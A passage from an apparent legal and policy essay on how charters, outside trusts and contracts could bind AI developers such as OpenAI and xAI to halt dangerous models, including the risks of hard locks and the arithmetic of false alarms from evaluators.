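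Under the resulting agreements, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to hold back a model when it sees a danger, but no stated finding gives it a duty to do so. A stockholder could not sue OpenAI for continuing to train after a finding of danger.

OpenAI also signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) that describes terms its charter must contain. One requires the directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the ordinary duty to balance interests under section 365. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that reviewed the 20 concessions OpenAI made to the two attorneys general, considers this requirement the most important.

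The charter also restricts changes that would "disproportionately and adversely affect" the foundation's Class N stock, including changes made "by way of merger or otherwise". That wording follows *Avatex*, so it would probably cover a conversion that removed the foundation's power to appoint directors. OpenAI created the corporation in 2025, too late for section 266(k) to apply, so the argument that the restriction covers conversions depends on the words "or otherwise".

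A conversion that removed only the safety rule would be a closer question. That rule protects the public, not the foundation "in its capacity as" a Class N stockholder, and OpenAI could argue that losing it affects all stockholders alike. The Delaware Supreme Court's reasoning in the Fox and Snap case would support that argument. The foundation could still replace the directors before they approved such a move. Its supporters could argue that dropping the safety rule is itself a safety issue, so the directors could not justify it by citing lower taxes or easier fundraising.

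The attorneys general are a separate obstacle. OpenAI agreed to give them advance notice of significant governance changes, which would presumably include leaving Delaware. A right to notice does not let them block the move, but the California memorandum is an agreement outside the charter, so the corporation would remain bound by it after converting. However, enforcement depends on elected officials, and a future attorney general could agree to change the terms or take less interest in them.

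### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation. By May 2024 it had given up that status but remained a Nevada corporation. It combined with the social network X in 2025, and Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX had moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024 and has since gone public, with Musk still in control.

xAI has no publicly known duty to stop, and benefit corporation status would not have created one. But its history is a useful test of the drafting options because the company changed its purpose, its owner and its parent's governing law in under three years, mostly without a conversion. A supermajority clause would have done little at a company where Musk and his allies held enough votes to meet it. After an acquisition, the clause does nothing because the parent owns all the voting stock.

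A veto share held by an outside trust could have survived the acquisition if SpaceX had been unable to cancel it in the deal, and so could a contract with an outside party. Either would also have had to bind affiliates. Otherwise, SpaceX could have trained the next model in a different subsidiary and left the duty with a company that had no training to stop.

### The case against hard locks

A company that can't remove its duty to stop may be unable to correct a mistake in it. AI has changed so quickly that a trigger written in 2023 may describe the wrong danger by 2027. A clause about attacks on power grids might halt a model that utilities need for defense, or fail to halt one that is dangerous in a way nobody had considered. Ordinary charters can be amended for good reason, since drafters can't foresee everything.

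Guardians can also make things worse. Fortune (2026) describes a paper on OpenAI that warns of "Ben & Jerry's risk", the danger that people appointed to protect a mission will both hurt investors and defeat the mission. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. After a political backlash, Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company over the directors' objections, and sales in the territory continued.

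A veto holder may also refuse a sensible change to get something in return. An investor with 26% of the votes could block any exit under a 75% rule, and might consent only if the company bought its shares at a high price. A trust with no financial stake is less likely to ask for money, but it might want more influence over research or board appointments. The threat is greatest when the company urgently needs cash or a merger partner.

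A further objection is that if one developer stops and its rivals do not, a less careful company may create the danger anyway. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic is unwilling to slow down on its own and wants limits across the industry.

Drafters can address much of this by making the restrictions narrower. The veto can cover only the duty to stop, so that the trust has no say over an ordinary financing or a move that keeps the duty. If the trust doesn't answer a request within 30 days, an arbitrator can decide. The charter can also let the trust and an independent evaluator update the trigger together, without a stockholder vote. But each exception gives the company another way to weaken the duty, so the company should not pay or appoint anyone who can approve a change.

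The objection about rivals is strong against a promise to stop all AI research, but weaker against a duty to suspend a particular model that can attack a power grid, because suspending that model removes one source of danger even if others remain. Ben & Jerry's is also an imperfect comparison, because its directors had to interpret a broad social mission and the dispute was over what that mission required. A trust that enforces an outside evaluator's written finding has much less to interpret.

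This makes the quality of the finding more important. Suppose an evaluator tests a developer's models every three months and wrongly reports a danger 2% of the time. Over five years, the developer has about a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. If the charter required a second evaluator with the same error rate to agree, and their errors were independent, the chance of a false alarm would fall to about 0.8%. But if each evaluator catches a dangerous model 90% of the time, both would catch it only 81% of the time.

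A better rule might halt the model immediately at the first finding of danger and lift the halt after 30 days unless a second evaluator confirms the finding. A false alarm would then usually stop the model for only a month. The contract or charter should set this timetable in advance, because a company facing an expensive halt has a strong incentive to argue that the evaluator was wrong.
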